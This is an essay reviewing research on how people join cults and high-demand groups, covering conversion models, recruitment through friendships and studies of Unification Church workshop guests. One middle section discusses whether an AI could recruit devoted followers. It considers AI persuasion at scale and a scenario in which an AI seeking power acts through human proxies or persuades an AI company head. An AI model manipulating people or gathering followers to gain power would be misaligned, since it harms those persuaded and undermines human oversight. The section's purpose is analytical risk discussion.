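Much of Lofland and Stark's model fit poorly when other researchers tested it on other groups. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, applied it to Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose members chant to a sacred scroll and do not have to live communally. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half. He and Phillips also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper, 330 of which gave enough detail about how the member had joined.

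Members described about three personal problems each from before they joined, which seems to support the tension condition, but many said they had noticed the problems only afterwards. One man recalled having thought he was "pretty cool" until chanting showed him that his life was "a dead thing". Surveys had found similar problems among Americans in general. At least 78% of the 330 had not been religious seekers. Most mentioned an event such as a divorce or a lost job, but when they spoke of a turning point they usually meant something that happened after they had joined. One woman dated her real commitment to a convention at which the movement's leader turned, waved in her direction and gave her a V sign.

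Friends or relatives had recruited 82% of the 330 people. Yet these recruits did not need to loosen their ties to outsiders, and some got on better with their families and roommates after joining. The movement encouraged members to keep up outside friendships because it saw every outsider as a future member. Simply weighing ties inside the group against ties outside it gives the wrong prediction for a group like this.

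Snow and Phillips kept only two of the seven conditions, the bond with a member and intensive interaction, and thought conversion of any kind highly unlikely without them. Their evidence is better at ruling conditions out than at confirming them. Some converts had never been seekers, which shows that people can convert without seeking. But finding that converts had friends in the movement does not show that friendship made them more likely to convert, because the testimonies leave out people who had friends there and never joined. Snow and Phillips criticized the evidence on tension for lacking a comparison group, and the same objection applies to their own finding about friendship.

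In a 1977 study, Max Heirich compared Catholics who had become Pentecostals with a matched sample who had not. Many of the Pentecostals reported high levels of stress, but this did not significantly distinguish them from the others, according to Greil and Rudy (1984) in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* Without the matched sample, Heirich could easily have concluded that stress drives people to convert. However, his subjects were joining a movement within their own church, so the result may not apply to people who leave home to live in a commune.

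Converts' stories may produce this kind of illusion because any story needs some trouble to start it and a main character whose earlier life prepares us for the ending. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, argues that Lofland and Stark may have mistaken these requirements for stages of conversion. A convert who explains how she was saved has to say what she was saved from. The objection applies most to tension and seeking. Greil and Rudy trust converts more on events than on past feelings, and who introduced someone to a group is an event that others can confirm. Lofland and Stark also saw some things firsthand, including the newly married student in tears.

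Greil and Rudy reviewed ten case studies, including the original. Bonds with members mattered in eight, and neutralised ties to outsiders mattered in six. They say that intensive interaction was important in all ten, but this is generous. Their table shows no evidence either way for the Mormon study, and they count a UFO group because it demanded a great deal of commitment, even though its leaders discouraged members from interacting much.

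Their most useful result is that the importance of seeking and of losing outside ties depended on the kind of group. Both mattered in groups that the public looked down on and that made members change their whole way of life, such as Hare Krishna and the Unification Church, but not in groups like Nichiren Shoshu, whose members kept their jobs and respectability. This makes sense if outsiders hinder joining only when they disapprove of the group. It also supports part of the original model for high-demand groups, the ones families tend to object to. Lofland had complained that researchers kept applying his scheme instead of developing their own.

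Two of the ten cases challenge the view that friendship is essential. In the study of Mormon converts, bonds played no important role, contrary to the Washington records. Greil and Rudy discount the study because it measured people joining a church and not any change in their outlook. But the Washington records also count people joining, so this objection would weaken both. The other case is the UFO group led by a couple known as Bo and Peep, which later became Heaven's Gate. Recruits almost never formed close ties with members before joining and got little support from them even after deciding to join. They were already interested in such ideas and saw joining as the next step in their search. They seem to have joined by choice but not through friends, so one half of the sociological view can hold without the other.

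James R. Lewis, a scholar of new religions, has since questioned whether people usually join through friends. In *Cracks in the Network Conversion Paradigm* (2012), he examined data on a variety of new religions and found that existing social networks were not always the main point of contact. He also found that a movement's main source of recruits changes as it develops. He argues that researchers had missed this partly because they assumed that members of different groups were much alike, and partly because they usually studied a group at one moment. The Unification Church, for example, grew through friends in Kim's day, but the recruiters for Booneville approached strangers.

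Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, still considers recruitment through social ties close to a law, at least for successful religious groups. He notes one study which found that China's illegal house churches recruited many people from outside members' networks. In response, he cites research which found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first met Christianity through relatives, neighbours or acquaintances, though that research did not address the earlier study directly. Limiting the law to successful groups also makes it harder to disprove, since a group that recruits strangers and stays small no longer counts against it. Lewis's finding concerns first contact, and a stranger met at a bus stop can become a friend within a week. Snow and Phillips believed that strangers had become friends in this way with the 18% of Nichiren Shoshu members they recruited.

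### When somebody plans the friendship

If friendships can form that quickly, a group can also form them deliberately. Lofland and Stark mention in a footnote that Kim's followers recruited mainly by attending other people's religious gatherings and posing as seekers. Lester went to one such gathering, a retreat, where a young housewife felt "such love for him" before they had spoken. When she sought him out, he took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was on earth. Her feelings were real and helped to draw her in, but Lester had gone to the retreat under false pretences to find converts.

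Other groups made friendship part of their recruitment procedures. Nichiren Shoshu usually made the recruiter responsible for the new member, with instructions to build "a warm and close relationship". A Mormon church magazine told readers to get close to their neighbours while avoiding or playing down religion, and to mention their own membership only later. The affection could still be sincere, since a member who believes she is saving her neighbour's soul may be very fond of him.

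The coercive and sociological accounts therefore overlap more than the dispute between them suggests. In another footnote, Lofland and Stark cite Schein's prisoners and their reformed cellmates to support their point about friends' opinions. Theodore Long and Jeffrey Hadden argued in 1983 that an organisation can put pressure on a person who also takes an active part in joining it. Greil and Rudy agree. They object only to the claim that something psychologically unique happens in cults, since they think groups of every kind teach newcomers their outlook in the same way.

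One of Lofland and Stark's cases shows how hard it can be to tell choice from pressure. The German immigrant's older sister had her own apartment and a mild interest in the group. Members spent about eleven months getting her to move in with them, using what Lofland and Stark call "subtle and not-so-subtle pressures". Within two months of moving she was completely dedicated, and she later went back to Germany as a missionary. A sociologist can point out that she was free to refuse throughout and did so for most of a year, while Singer would ask what the members had told her about the life she was moving into.

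Ruth's classmate kept quiet about belonging to a group, so Ruth chose her friend without knowing something that would probably have mattered to her. It also matters whether her new friends would have kept seeing her if she had refused to join. If the classmate would still have had coffee with her, the friendship gave Ruth a reason to join but did not depend on it. If all three new friends would have stopped calling, she had to join to keep them, and the fewer other friends she had, the more she would have lost by refusing. Researchers could find out which is more common by following people who turn a group down, but most of the studies in this dispute started with people who had joined.

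## What writers on AI conclude from the low success of cults

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the record of cult recruitment to consider whether a very capable AI system could win devoted followers. Cults are among the few cases in which people have tried hard to do this with strangers, and most of the strangers refused. Some writers conclude that people are hard to win over, whoever is trying, while others conclude that human recruiters failed because they ran out of time.

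### Two arguments from one record

The argument for a persuasion ceiling runs as follows.

1. For centuries, able people have tried very hard to win devoted followers.
2. Even the best of them won over only a small share of the people they approached.
3. If much greater skill could win a much larger share, the most skilled of them would have come closer to doing it.
4. So the main limit on recruitment is the resistance of the people approached, not the skill of the recruiter.
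5. A more intelligent recruiter would meet the same resistance, and would therefore do little better.

The argument for a recruiter bottleneck starts from how people join.

1. People usually join after somebody they like has given them weeks or months of attention.
2. A human recruiter can give this to only a few people at once, and few recruiters are very good at it.
3. So most of those who refused never had long, skilful attention, and their refusals say little about how they would have responded to it.
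4. An AI system could give such attention to a very large number of people at once.
5. So the human record does not tell us how many people an AI system would win over.

The bottleneck argument has the more modest conclusion, since it is consistent with an AI failing too. The ceiling argument depends heavily on its claim about skill. All the recruiters in the record were human and had the same number of hours in a day, so the differences between them may be too small to show what a large increase in ability would do.

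The bottleneck argument does not easily explain why most of Barker's workshop guests, who did get attention, did not join even after days surrounded by members. A defender can reply that a few days is a short time, and that everyone heard much the same lectures. Both arguments also assume that groups wanted everybody they approached, which isn't true of a group that screens its recruits.

### Nostalgebraist and Scott Alexander

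The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who normally avoid cults. A reader quoted this, along with a reply by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 92* (2024).

Alexander thought that anyone who treats the most extreme observed case as the limit has to give a reason. He wrote that Socrates might have supposed nothing gets colder than about 40°F (4°C), since Athens rarely did. Physicists found the real limit, absolute zero, through experiment and theory, and nobody has done anything similar for persuasion. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that Hubbard was the limit, but nostalgebraist had said only that going further might not be possible. It also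 doesn't show whether human persuaders are close to the limit or far from it.

Alexander also denied that Hubbard was the most successful case. He suggested that Hubbard may only show how far a leader can get "before we stop calling them a cult leader". Hitler joined a party of 55 people and went on to rule Germany. Muhammad converted his family, then his friends, and had conquered Arabia by the time he died. This correction is useful because a study of only the groups still called cults leaves out those that grew into religions or governments.

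But these men did not succeed by persuasion alone. Under Hitler, the Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had begun. Alexander cites an estimate of 90% approval for Hitler during the war, but Germans could not safely say they disapproved. Muhammad's successors spread their rule by conquest. The examples show that one person can start a movement that comes to govern millions, which is different from being able to win over most of the people one talks to.

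### Barnes and the time spent with each person

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the testing organisation METR, gave an early version of the bottleneck argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), drawing heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field. She conceded much of the sceptics' case about short encounters. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have little effect, only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success. She also supplied some of the theory that Alexander found missing, arguing that people who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly in our evolutionary past, so we should not expect to find many easy ways to manipulate people.

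But Barnes thought persuasion was "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". She thought friends and partners probably change people's views far more than campaigns do, though she admitted that good data are hard to get. Her lower bound on what is possible was what the most charismatic humans could achieve with plenty of time with one person and plenty of information about them. On this view, an AI no more persuasive than an opinionated spouse could have a large effect if many people spent a lot of time with it.

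She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort.

| System | Effect on about half of the people who try it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly persuasive AI | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
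| Companion | They form an emotional bond over some months, and it sways their opinions as a fairly charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it before their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". None of the systems has to get anyone to quit a job or move into a shared house, so they have a much easier task than Ruth's group did. Barnes's essay also considers cults. In its middle scenario, ten years ahead, 1% of people have given money to a cult that uses AI or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one.

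The assistant would earn trust by being right whenever its users could check, which is a normal reason to trust an adviser. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), which counts Barnes's essay among the literature on AI persuasion, notes that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. So it could be hard to tell whether such an assistant had recruited somebody or just advised them well.

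Barnes argued that an AI could practise persuasion far more than a human recruiter could. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people for 30 million ten-minute conversations with it. That is 5 million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work for one recruiter. She warned, however, that what people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide to whether they have changed for good. She also argued that the AI would not need to change anyone for good, as long as people came back before the effect wore off. An AI companion on someone's phone could provide daily the support that Schein thought new beliefs needed to last.

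Later writers put more weight on skill. Mowshowitz called it absurd to think that humans are close to the limit of persuasion. He imagined an AI that could imitate the best human persuaders, but with unlimited time to think. It would also read every signal accurately, make no emotional mistakes, and rehearse conversations against simulated people. How much the rehearsal would help depends on how well an AI could simulate a particular stranger, which nobody knows.

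Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports on four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 short conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans unless the researchers artificially constrained the AI. This is strong evidence against the idea that humans are already as persuasive as anything can be, at least in writing. But the experiments measured opinions on policy and gifts to charity, which people change far more readily than how they live.

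### What an AI recruiter would lack

Sceptics also argue that charisma depends on circumstances, which intelligence cannot supply. Rasputin had great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, but they believed that he could heal their sick son, and the Tsarina was isolated at court. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues more generally that social dynamics and the history of ideas help to decide who gains power over others. *The Cult Deficit* gives this weak support. It finds that new cults became more common from the 1950s, peaked in the 1970s and 1980s and have declined since, even though would-be leaders were presumably no more gifted in 1975 than they are now. But the data come from a podcast about cults, and recent groups may not yet be notorious enough to feature in one.

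*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that an AI could wait for the right circumstances, as Lenin did for years until a war gave him his chance. It could also back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay questions whether dictators were merely lucky, because openly wanting that much power is rare in general but common among dictators. That is good evidence that ambition helps, but not that ambitious people often succeed. If one in a million people with that ambition became a dictator and nobody else ever did, every dictator would be ambitious and almost every ambitious person would still fail. An AI facing those odds would have to back a great many people.

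A further objection is that people usually know when they are talking to a machine. Ruth would have found it awkward to turn down her classmate, who might have been hurt, but she could easily have closed a chatbot's window. Barnes pointed out, however, that people had grown attached even to very weak systems, such as ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites cases of "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that take hold during heavy use of chatbots, in which some people have wrecked their lives. It accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, so their cases are weak evidence of how most people would respond. The objection also does not apply where an AI can pass as a human.

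An AI also has less to offer than a human group. Ruth's group gave her three friends, a room and something to do at weekends, while an AI by itself cannot give anyone a job, status among their peers or somebody to eat dinner with. Followers could provide these things for it. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable AI that brings together talented people who would never otherwise have cooperated. Relying on followers answers the objection, but part of the bottleneck returns because they have limited time too.

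### How few followers might be enough

Barnes had mostly considered what states, companies and ideologies might do with persuasive AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers instead how an AI that wanted power for itself could get it, and argues that it would need little more persuasive ability than some humans have had. The AI could act through human proxies, and it would not have to win over most people.

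The author accepts that converts are hard to win and that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and adoption, but notes that AI companies reach almost a billion people through their chatbots. Mormon missionaries going door to door converted one person in a thousand, and at that rate a billion people would yield a million converts. There is no reason to expect a machine to match a church's rate, but even a rate a hundred times lower would yield 10,000. So even if the ceiling argument is right that only a small share of people can be won over, the number could still be large enough to worry about.

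Copying would have this effect even if tailoring the message to each person added nothing. Advertisers and religions already aim different messages at different kinds of people, so tailoring messages to each individual rather than to a hundred kinds of people may add little.

The essay also suggests that an AI might only need to win over the head of an AI company. Low success rates matter much more in this scenario, because a recruiter who succeeds with one person in a thousand can find followers by approaching enough people, but will almost certainly fail with any particular person chosen in advance. The scenario therefore depends on company heads being unusually easy to persuade. The essay argues that they are, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built.

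The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice a new way of gaining power and push back. The author replies that such resistance has failed in times of crisis. The history of cults gives the friend's view some support, since families, courts and legislatures did respond to them, though often years after the groups had done harm.

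### Facts that would separate the two readings

How many people an AI could recruit depends partly on who is susceptible. If the people who join cults share lasting traits that most people lack, an AI would run out of recruits however many conversations it held. If they are ordinary people who have just moved or lost a job, far more people will be open to recruitment at some point in their lives, and an AI that stayed in touch for years could be talking to them when that happens.

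The most direct test is whether conversion rates keep rising as recruiters spend more time with the same kinds of people. A continued rise would suggest that recruiters' time is the limit, and a plateau would suggest that persuasion has a ceiling. The Mormon records seem to show a rise, but members chose which friends to invite, so those friends may already have been more receptive.

How long members stay determines how large a group can get. Suppose a group gains 1,000 members each year and then loses half of its total membership before the next intake. Its membership just after each intake will approach but never exceed 2,000. An AI could raise that limit to 20,000 by recruiting ten times as many people, or by keeping 95% of members each year instead of half, with no extra recruits.

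How much a ceiling on recruitment matters, if there is one, depends on what followers can do for a leader. If a few dozen devoted people with the right skills can cause a disaster, even a very low ceiling gives little protection. The low success of human recruiters is more reassuring if a leader needs many followers who stay for years.

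## Whether joining depends on circumstances or on personality

Ruth had just moved to a new city when her classmate asked her for coffee. Two years earlier, with her sister and old friends nearby, she might have refused everything that followed. Or she may be the kind of person who would have joined some demanding group eventually, wherever she lived.

The *personality* hypothesis is that a small minority of people are susceptible to high-demand groups for most of their lives, because of lasting traits such as emotional dependence or a strong need for certainty, and that everyone else will refuse whenever a group asks. The *circumstances* hypothesis is that ordinary people become susceptible at particular moments, such as after a move, a bereavement or the end of a relationship, and are hard to recruit the rest of the time.

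One year's recruitment figures can't show whether joining depends on personality or circumstances. If 1% of the people a group approaches join, those people may always be susceptible, or everyone may be susceptible 1% of the time. The two explanations lead to very different totals over a lifetime. If 2% of people are permanently susceptible, groups can never recruit more than 2%, however often they ask. Suppose instead that people become susceptible during major upheavals, and that one adult in ten has one in any given year. If upheavals struck at random, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so more than 98% of people would be open to recruitment at some time. The true figure would be lower, because some people move house or change partners every few years while others stay put for decades. Fewer still would join, since a group has to approach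 them at the right moment and most may still turn it down.

The clearest test of whether joining depends on circumstances or personality would be to invite the same people again some years later. If it depends on personality, nearly everyone who refused the first time would refuse again, but if it depends on circumstances, some whose lives had changed would accept. Researchers have mostly had to compare joiners with other people at a single time instead.

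### Members, guests and outsiders

Barker's study of the Unification Church in Britain is the best of these comparisons. BRIN, a catalogue of British surveys on religion, lists her samples from 1978 and 1979 as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one. Barker explains in *In God's Name* that she compared people who joined with guests who didn't, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the church. Members and guests had heard much the same lectures, so the differences between them help to show which guests join. Comparing both groups with the outsiders helps to show who attends in the first place.

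The joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class young people who hoped to improve the world and were often looking for a religious way to do it. They were not weak or highly suggestible. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book on the study, Sexton (1984) reports that two-thirds of Western members were men and that members were no less educated than other people. Unhappy homes did not explain why they joined. Barker thought it was often easier to see converts as joining because of their family background than in spite of it, since their parents had raised them to be idealistic and to achieve things.

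Some of Barker's results suggest that timing mattered. Members tended to have had a dip in happiness and self-confidence later in life than is normal, which Sexton calls a delayed adolescence. Barker also asked people what their ideal in life had been when the church approached them. The answer that best distinguished members from everyone else was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. A person can feel that way for six months or for life, so the answer could reflect either circumstances or personality. Members also gave this answer after the church had told them what that "something" was, which may have affected how they remembered their earlier feelings.

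Barker found more similarities between British members and British outsiders than between British members and members in Europe or America. This is evidence against a distinctive Moonie personality, which members in different countries should have shared. But they could still have had one decisive trait in common, because nationality affects the answers to so many questions that it could easily obscure a single shared trait.

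### Distress before joining

Psychiatrists found more unhappiness among members than Barker did. Galanter and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, gave a 216-item questionnaire to 237 members of the Unification Church. The members scored below people of the same age and sex on a scale of general well-being, and they remembered having significantly more neurotic distress before they converted. Galanter later used the term "relief effect" for the improvement that converts describe.

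These answers don't show whether a member had been unhappy since childhood or only since the previous spring. They are also weak evidence that the church relieved anyone's distress. Most low points pass, so people who join at one would on average feel better a year later even if they hadn't joined. Converts may also exaggerate their earlier troubles, as McKinnon's point about conversion stories suggests.

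Langone (1993), in *Research on destructive cults*, doubts that the members who answered such questionnaires were typical. Galanter got almost complete cooperation from the church, while another team posted 100 questionnaires to current members of various groups and received no replies. In a later study, every engaged member at a meeting organised by the church completed Galanter's questionnaire, but only 66% of the married members did so when it came by post. Those who didn't reply may have been the ones with bad experiences.

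Langone also quotes a statistical criticism. To show that members' well-being improved long after they joined, Galanter compared the 237 established members with only nine people who had joined after the 21-day workshop he studied in *Psychological induction into the large-group*. The smaller group's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 20 against 17. An ordinary t-test assumes equal spread in both groups, so on these figures it would understate the uncertainty in the difference by about 14%. The small sample is a much bigger weakness than this modest error.

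The same sort of bias can make members look healthier than they are. In 1979, two researchers found cult members to be psychologically normal. They had said they would present their findings in court if asked, and many members took part for that reason. Langone points out that these members had an obvious interest in appearing sane. In studies that used the MMPI, a standard personality test, members also scored high on the scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably.

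Former members have less reason to protect the group, but interviews held after they leave cannot easily separate a psychiatric disorder that led them to join from one that the group or the departure caused. In *Cult membership*, Rousselet and colleagues (2017) interviewed 31 former members and found high rates of psychiatric disorder. The researchers had assumed from the outset that former members would show vulnerabilities like those of addicts. They likened membership to addiction because it brings relief at first and people persist with it despite the damage.

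For *Joining and leaving a new religious movement*, Buxant and Saroglou (2007) recruited 20 former members in Belgium through posters and advertisements, and 16 of them returned a questionnaire. They compared these answers with those of 113 current members of new or contested religious groups and with figures for the general population.

| Average score | Former members | Current members | General population |
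|---|---|---|---|
| Security with mother in childhood (1–7) | 3.00 | 3.96 | 3.74 |
| Avoidance of mother in childhood (1–7) | 2.47 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| Need for order (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.72 | 2.92 |
| Well-being in the past | 101 | 111 | 119 |
| Well-being at the time of the study | 113 | 115 | 114 |

Buxant and Saroglou concluded that these groups had given insecure and lonely people some of the affection they lacked. Both former and current members remembered a worse past than the general population did. But current members remembered feeling slightly more secure with their mothers than other Belgians did, so it isn't clear that people who join had less secure childhoods. Insecure childhoods may be more common among people who leave, as Buxant and Saroglou suggest, or leaving may have made former members remember their childhoods as worse.

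The former members' childhoods are also hard to interpret. Six of the 20 had entered their groups as children because their parents belonged, so an unhappy childhood cannot have led them to choose the group, and the group may have partly caused the unhappiness. On average, the 20 had spent 17 years as members and had left 8 years before the study, so many were recalling feelings from about 25 years earlier.

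Need for order is a better candidate for a lasting trait, because both current and former members scored higher than the general population. But Saroglou had already found a high need for order among religious people in general, so it may distinguish believers from unbelievers better than it distinguishes people who join high-demand groups from other religious people.

### When a life event is a cause

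Seven of the 20 former members in Belgium recalled a misfortune shortly before they joined. One had gone through several bankruptcies, depression and a suicide attempt. Another had breast cancer after losing both parents in a car accident. These stories seem to support the circumstances hypothesis, but Buxant and Saroglou had no figure for how many other Belgians had suffered similar misfortunes.

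An invented example shows why they needed one. Suppose 10% of people are in a life transition at any time, and being in one triples the chance of joining. A group approaches 10,000 people at random, and one in a thousand of those not in transition joins.

| | Approached | Chance of joining | Join | Do not join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a transition | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 997 |
| Not in a transition | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 8,991 |

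Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people are in a transition, and that being in one triples the chance of joining from 0.1% to 0.3%. Then 3 people in a transition and 9 settled people join, so 25% of the joiners are in a transition. That share, (0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), is the same however persuasive the group is, as long as a transition triples the chance. Although transitions have a large effect in this example, 997 of the 1,000 people in one still do not join, and most of the joiners are settled. A transition would have to multiply the chance of joining by nine for half the joiners to be in one.

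A researcher who interviewed only the 12 joiners would learn that 25% were in a transition, but not whether that was unusually high. If 25% of all people their age were in one, transitions would have had no effect. Ruth had just moved to a new city, but so had many of her fellow students, and most of them joined nothing. The share of joiners in a transition also depends on where a group recruits. Booneville's recruiters would have met many people in transition at bus stations, even if those people were no easier to persuade than anyone else.

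Researchers can avoid some of these errors by questioning people before most of them have joined anything. In the spring of 1980 the psychologists Zimbardo and Hartley surveyed 1,000 students at 20 high schools around San Francisco. Of these students, 54% said that someone from a group they thought was a cult had approached them. About half of all the students said they would at least consider going to a meeting if invited, though only 2% said they definitely would. Sixteen said they were already members of a group. Sex, race and age made no difference to whether students would consider an invitation.

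Among students nobody had approached, those who had moved house more often or more recently were more willing to consider a hypothetical invitation to a meeting. This is some of the better evidence that joining depends on circumstances, because it does not rely on converts explaining afterwards why they joined. But these willing students also had lower grades, so moving may not have been the reason, and willingness to attend a meeting does not show that they would join.

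Zimbardo and Hartley also tried to identify the students whom recruiters had approached, using 11 characteristics such as the father's occupation and how much television the student watched. They classified 61% of students correctly and concluded that contact was not random. But recruiters had approached 62% of the students in this analysis, so guessing "approached" every time would have done slightly better. They were better at predicting who would consider an invitation, with 72% correct, compared with 59% for guessing that everyone would refuse. But many of the characteristics they used for this were opinions about cults and recruiters, and it isn't surprising that students who thought better of cults were more willing to visit one.

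### Different groups attract different people

Recent writers often combine the two hypotheses. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) rejects the idea that everyone who joins an abusive group was already mentally ill, and attributes joining to a vulnerable situation together with a warm welcome. Yet its list of situational vulnerabilities includes a tendency towards emotional dependency, which sounds more like a personality trait. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical update cults* has a similar problem. It prefers the word "neediness" to mental illness because it attributes susceptibility to a person's stage of development or situation, but one of its examples is a man in lasting conflict over sex who joins a celibate group.

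His case also suggests that the person has to suit the group. CREST's *How beliefs may come and go* (2017) gives the simpler example of vegetarians, who are likely to be drawn to groups that teach that animal life is sacred. Barker describes a woman she calls Amy, who went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking on behalf of her movement. In her early twenties, Amy wanted to get away from an overbearing father. She had lost faith in traditional religion, was interested in yoga and wanted to do some good. She answered an advertisement for yoga classes and found that the organisers also ran schools for orphans and disaster relief.

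Barker thinks Amy would have been unlikely to join most new religions. Amy explained her devotion to the movement's guru by saying that she would have followed anyone who gave her attention at the time. If Barker is right, the match between Amy and the group was decisive, while Amy's own explanation puts more weight on the state she was in. Many of the Belgian former members seem to have been only loosely matched to their groups. Of the 14 who joined after the age of 17, only five said the group's ideas or practices attracted them. The other nine had been looking for company, answers or meaning in life.

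Another reason to doubt that a single type of person joins is Lewis's complaint, repeated in *Social Networks and Conversion* (2014), that researchers expect different groups to have members with similar profiles. Profiles can also change within a movement. Barker's *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* describes how movements change as a second generation grows up in them. Her profile of young, middle-class idealists therefore applies to the Unification Church in the 1970s and should not be expected to fit the members of a coaching business or Jehovah's Witnesses.

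The evidence is good enough to reject the strongest version of the personality hypothesis, that joiners are weak or disturbed, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone would join something at the right moment, because these researchers did not follow people through several upheavals and invitations. Lasting traits probably do matter, but an interest in religion or a liking for order may affect which group suits someone more than whether any group would. If so, the number of people who would join one group is a poor guide to the number who might join a group of some kind. For example, a woman who would walk out of a lecture on Sun Myung Moon's theology might still give her savings to a business coach in the year after her divorce.

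## How many of the people approached join, and how many stay

Ruth's group is imaginary, but workshops run by the Unification Church had similar results. Two researchers, Barker in London and Galanter in the United States, followed workshop guests until they joined or went home.

### Two sets of workshop guests

Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, explains that her figure of 90% who did not join comes from tracking more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Sexton, in his review of her book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Some later accounts give 8% and just under 4%. In either case, a little under half of those who joined were still members after two years.

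Barker's one-week threshold for joining is low, so someone who moved in for a fortnight and then changed their mind counts as a convert and later as a departure. A three-month threshold would have lowered the conversion rate and raised the retention rate, but left the same 4% at the end.

Galanter's study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, covered only 104 guests at workshops that ran in stages over 21 days. About 74 guests (71%) dropped out after the first two days, about 21 (20%) left later, and about 9 (9%) eventually joined.

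Barker calls these results remarkably similar to hers, and they are. But with nine joiners out of 104, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%, so the close match is partly luck.

If we count only the 30 people who stayed beyond the first two days, the conversion rate rises from 9% to 30%. The people who left early had felt less close to the group and accepted less of its teaching, so they would probably have been harder to convert if they had stayed. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that a longer workshop tripled anyone's chance of joining.

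### The guests who believed but did not join

Galanter tested guests at several points in the sequence. Those who continued after two days differed from those who went home in belief and in warmth towards the group, but the eventual joiners did not differ from the later dropouts on either measure. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church than the later dropouts.

Suppose two guests, Anna and Paul, both reach the second week fond of the members and half convinced that Moon is the messiah. Anna has a boyfriend who expects her home on Sunday, while Paul has recently moved and nobody expects him anywhere. Anna leaves and Paul joins. Her boyfriend may have talked her out of it, or she may simply have had more to give up. Galanter's result fits both explanations, and also Lofland and Stark's claim that ties to outsiders hold people back from joining.

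In either case, a better lecture would probably not have won Anna over, because she already believed as much as Paul did. Her case is evidence against the view that the church failed with most of its guests because its recruiters weren't persuasive enough. But Anna might still have joined later. Kim's followers spent about eleven months getting the German immigrant's sister to move in with them, and a recruiter with that much time might have waited until Anna's relationship ended.

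The finding rests on only 9 joiners and 21 late dropouts. With groups this small, their average scores had to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large gap, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the joiners may have believed somewhat more than the late dropouts without Galanter being able to detect it. The difference in outside ties was large enough to detect even in this small sample, though it could still be due to chance.

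### Whether 4% is high or low

Barker was responding to the claim that the church used almost irresistible and irreversible techniques on recruits, which anxious parents had been hearing about their adult children since the mid-1970s. Deprogrammers sometimes charged tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to undo the supposed damage. If the claim had been true, most guests would have joined and few would have left. By that standard, 10% and 4% are very low, and Barker concluded that the techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

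Langone and other defenders of the coercive view compared the Unification Church with ordinary evangelism. When the American preacher Billy Graham ended his rallies by inviting people to come forward and commit themselves to Christ, about 1% of the audience did so, then went home to their families and jobs. Almost 4% of the Unification Church's guests became full-time members and were still members two years later, which these writers found remarkable after such a short event.

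The two commitments are very different. Walking to the front of a stadium takes a few minutes, while full-time members of the church gave up their careers and spent long days selling flowers on the street. Counting members after two years is also a much stricter measure than counting those who come forward on the night.

But the starting groups also differ. Many people in Graham's audience were already committed Christians, so they had no reason to come forward. The workshop guests had agreed to stay overnight with strangers, which most people would refuse to do. If the church's recruiters had to approach just four people for each guest, 1% of the people they approached were members two years later, the same percentage as at Graham's rallies. Galanter's guests could also spend up to three weeks in workshops, so converts did not necessarily join after a single short event.

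Whether the 4% is high or low depends on the comparison. It is forty times the rate at which Mormon missionaries converted strangers on the doorstep, but less than a tenth of their rate when they met someone in a friend's home.

A fairer test would compare the church with a group that demands just as much but is open about it from the start, such as a monastery that invites people for a weekend. If 4% of the monastery's guests were living there two years later, the church's special methods would explain little of its recruitment. If only 0.1% were, Langone's side would have a better case, although the difference could also arise because the monastery turned away many people who wanted to stay or because the church's guests were freer to move.

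It would also help to know whether people the church deceived were more likely to join or to stay. Sexton reports that 18% of American members in Barker's study did not realise until after joining that the church was Moon's. These members could not have made an informed choice to join it, whatever the overall conversion rate. The other 82% apparently knew which church they were joining, though not necessarily what life in it would be like.

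### How many leave

Barker once said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain. The chair of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against cults, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because many recruits soon left. On Barker's London figures, about 100 people joined in 1979, and about 60 of them had left two years later.

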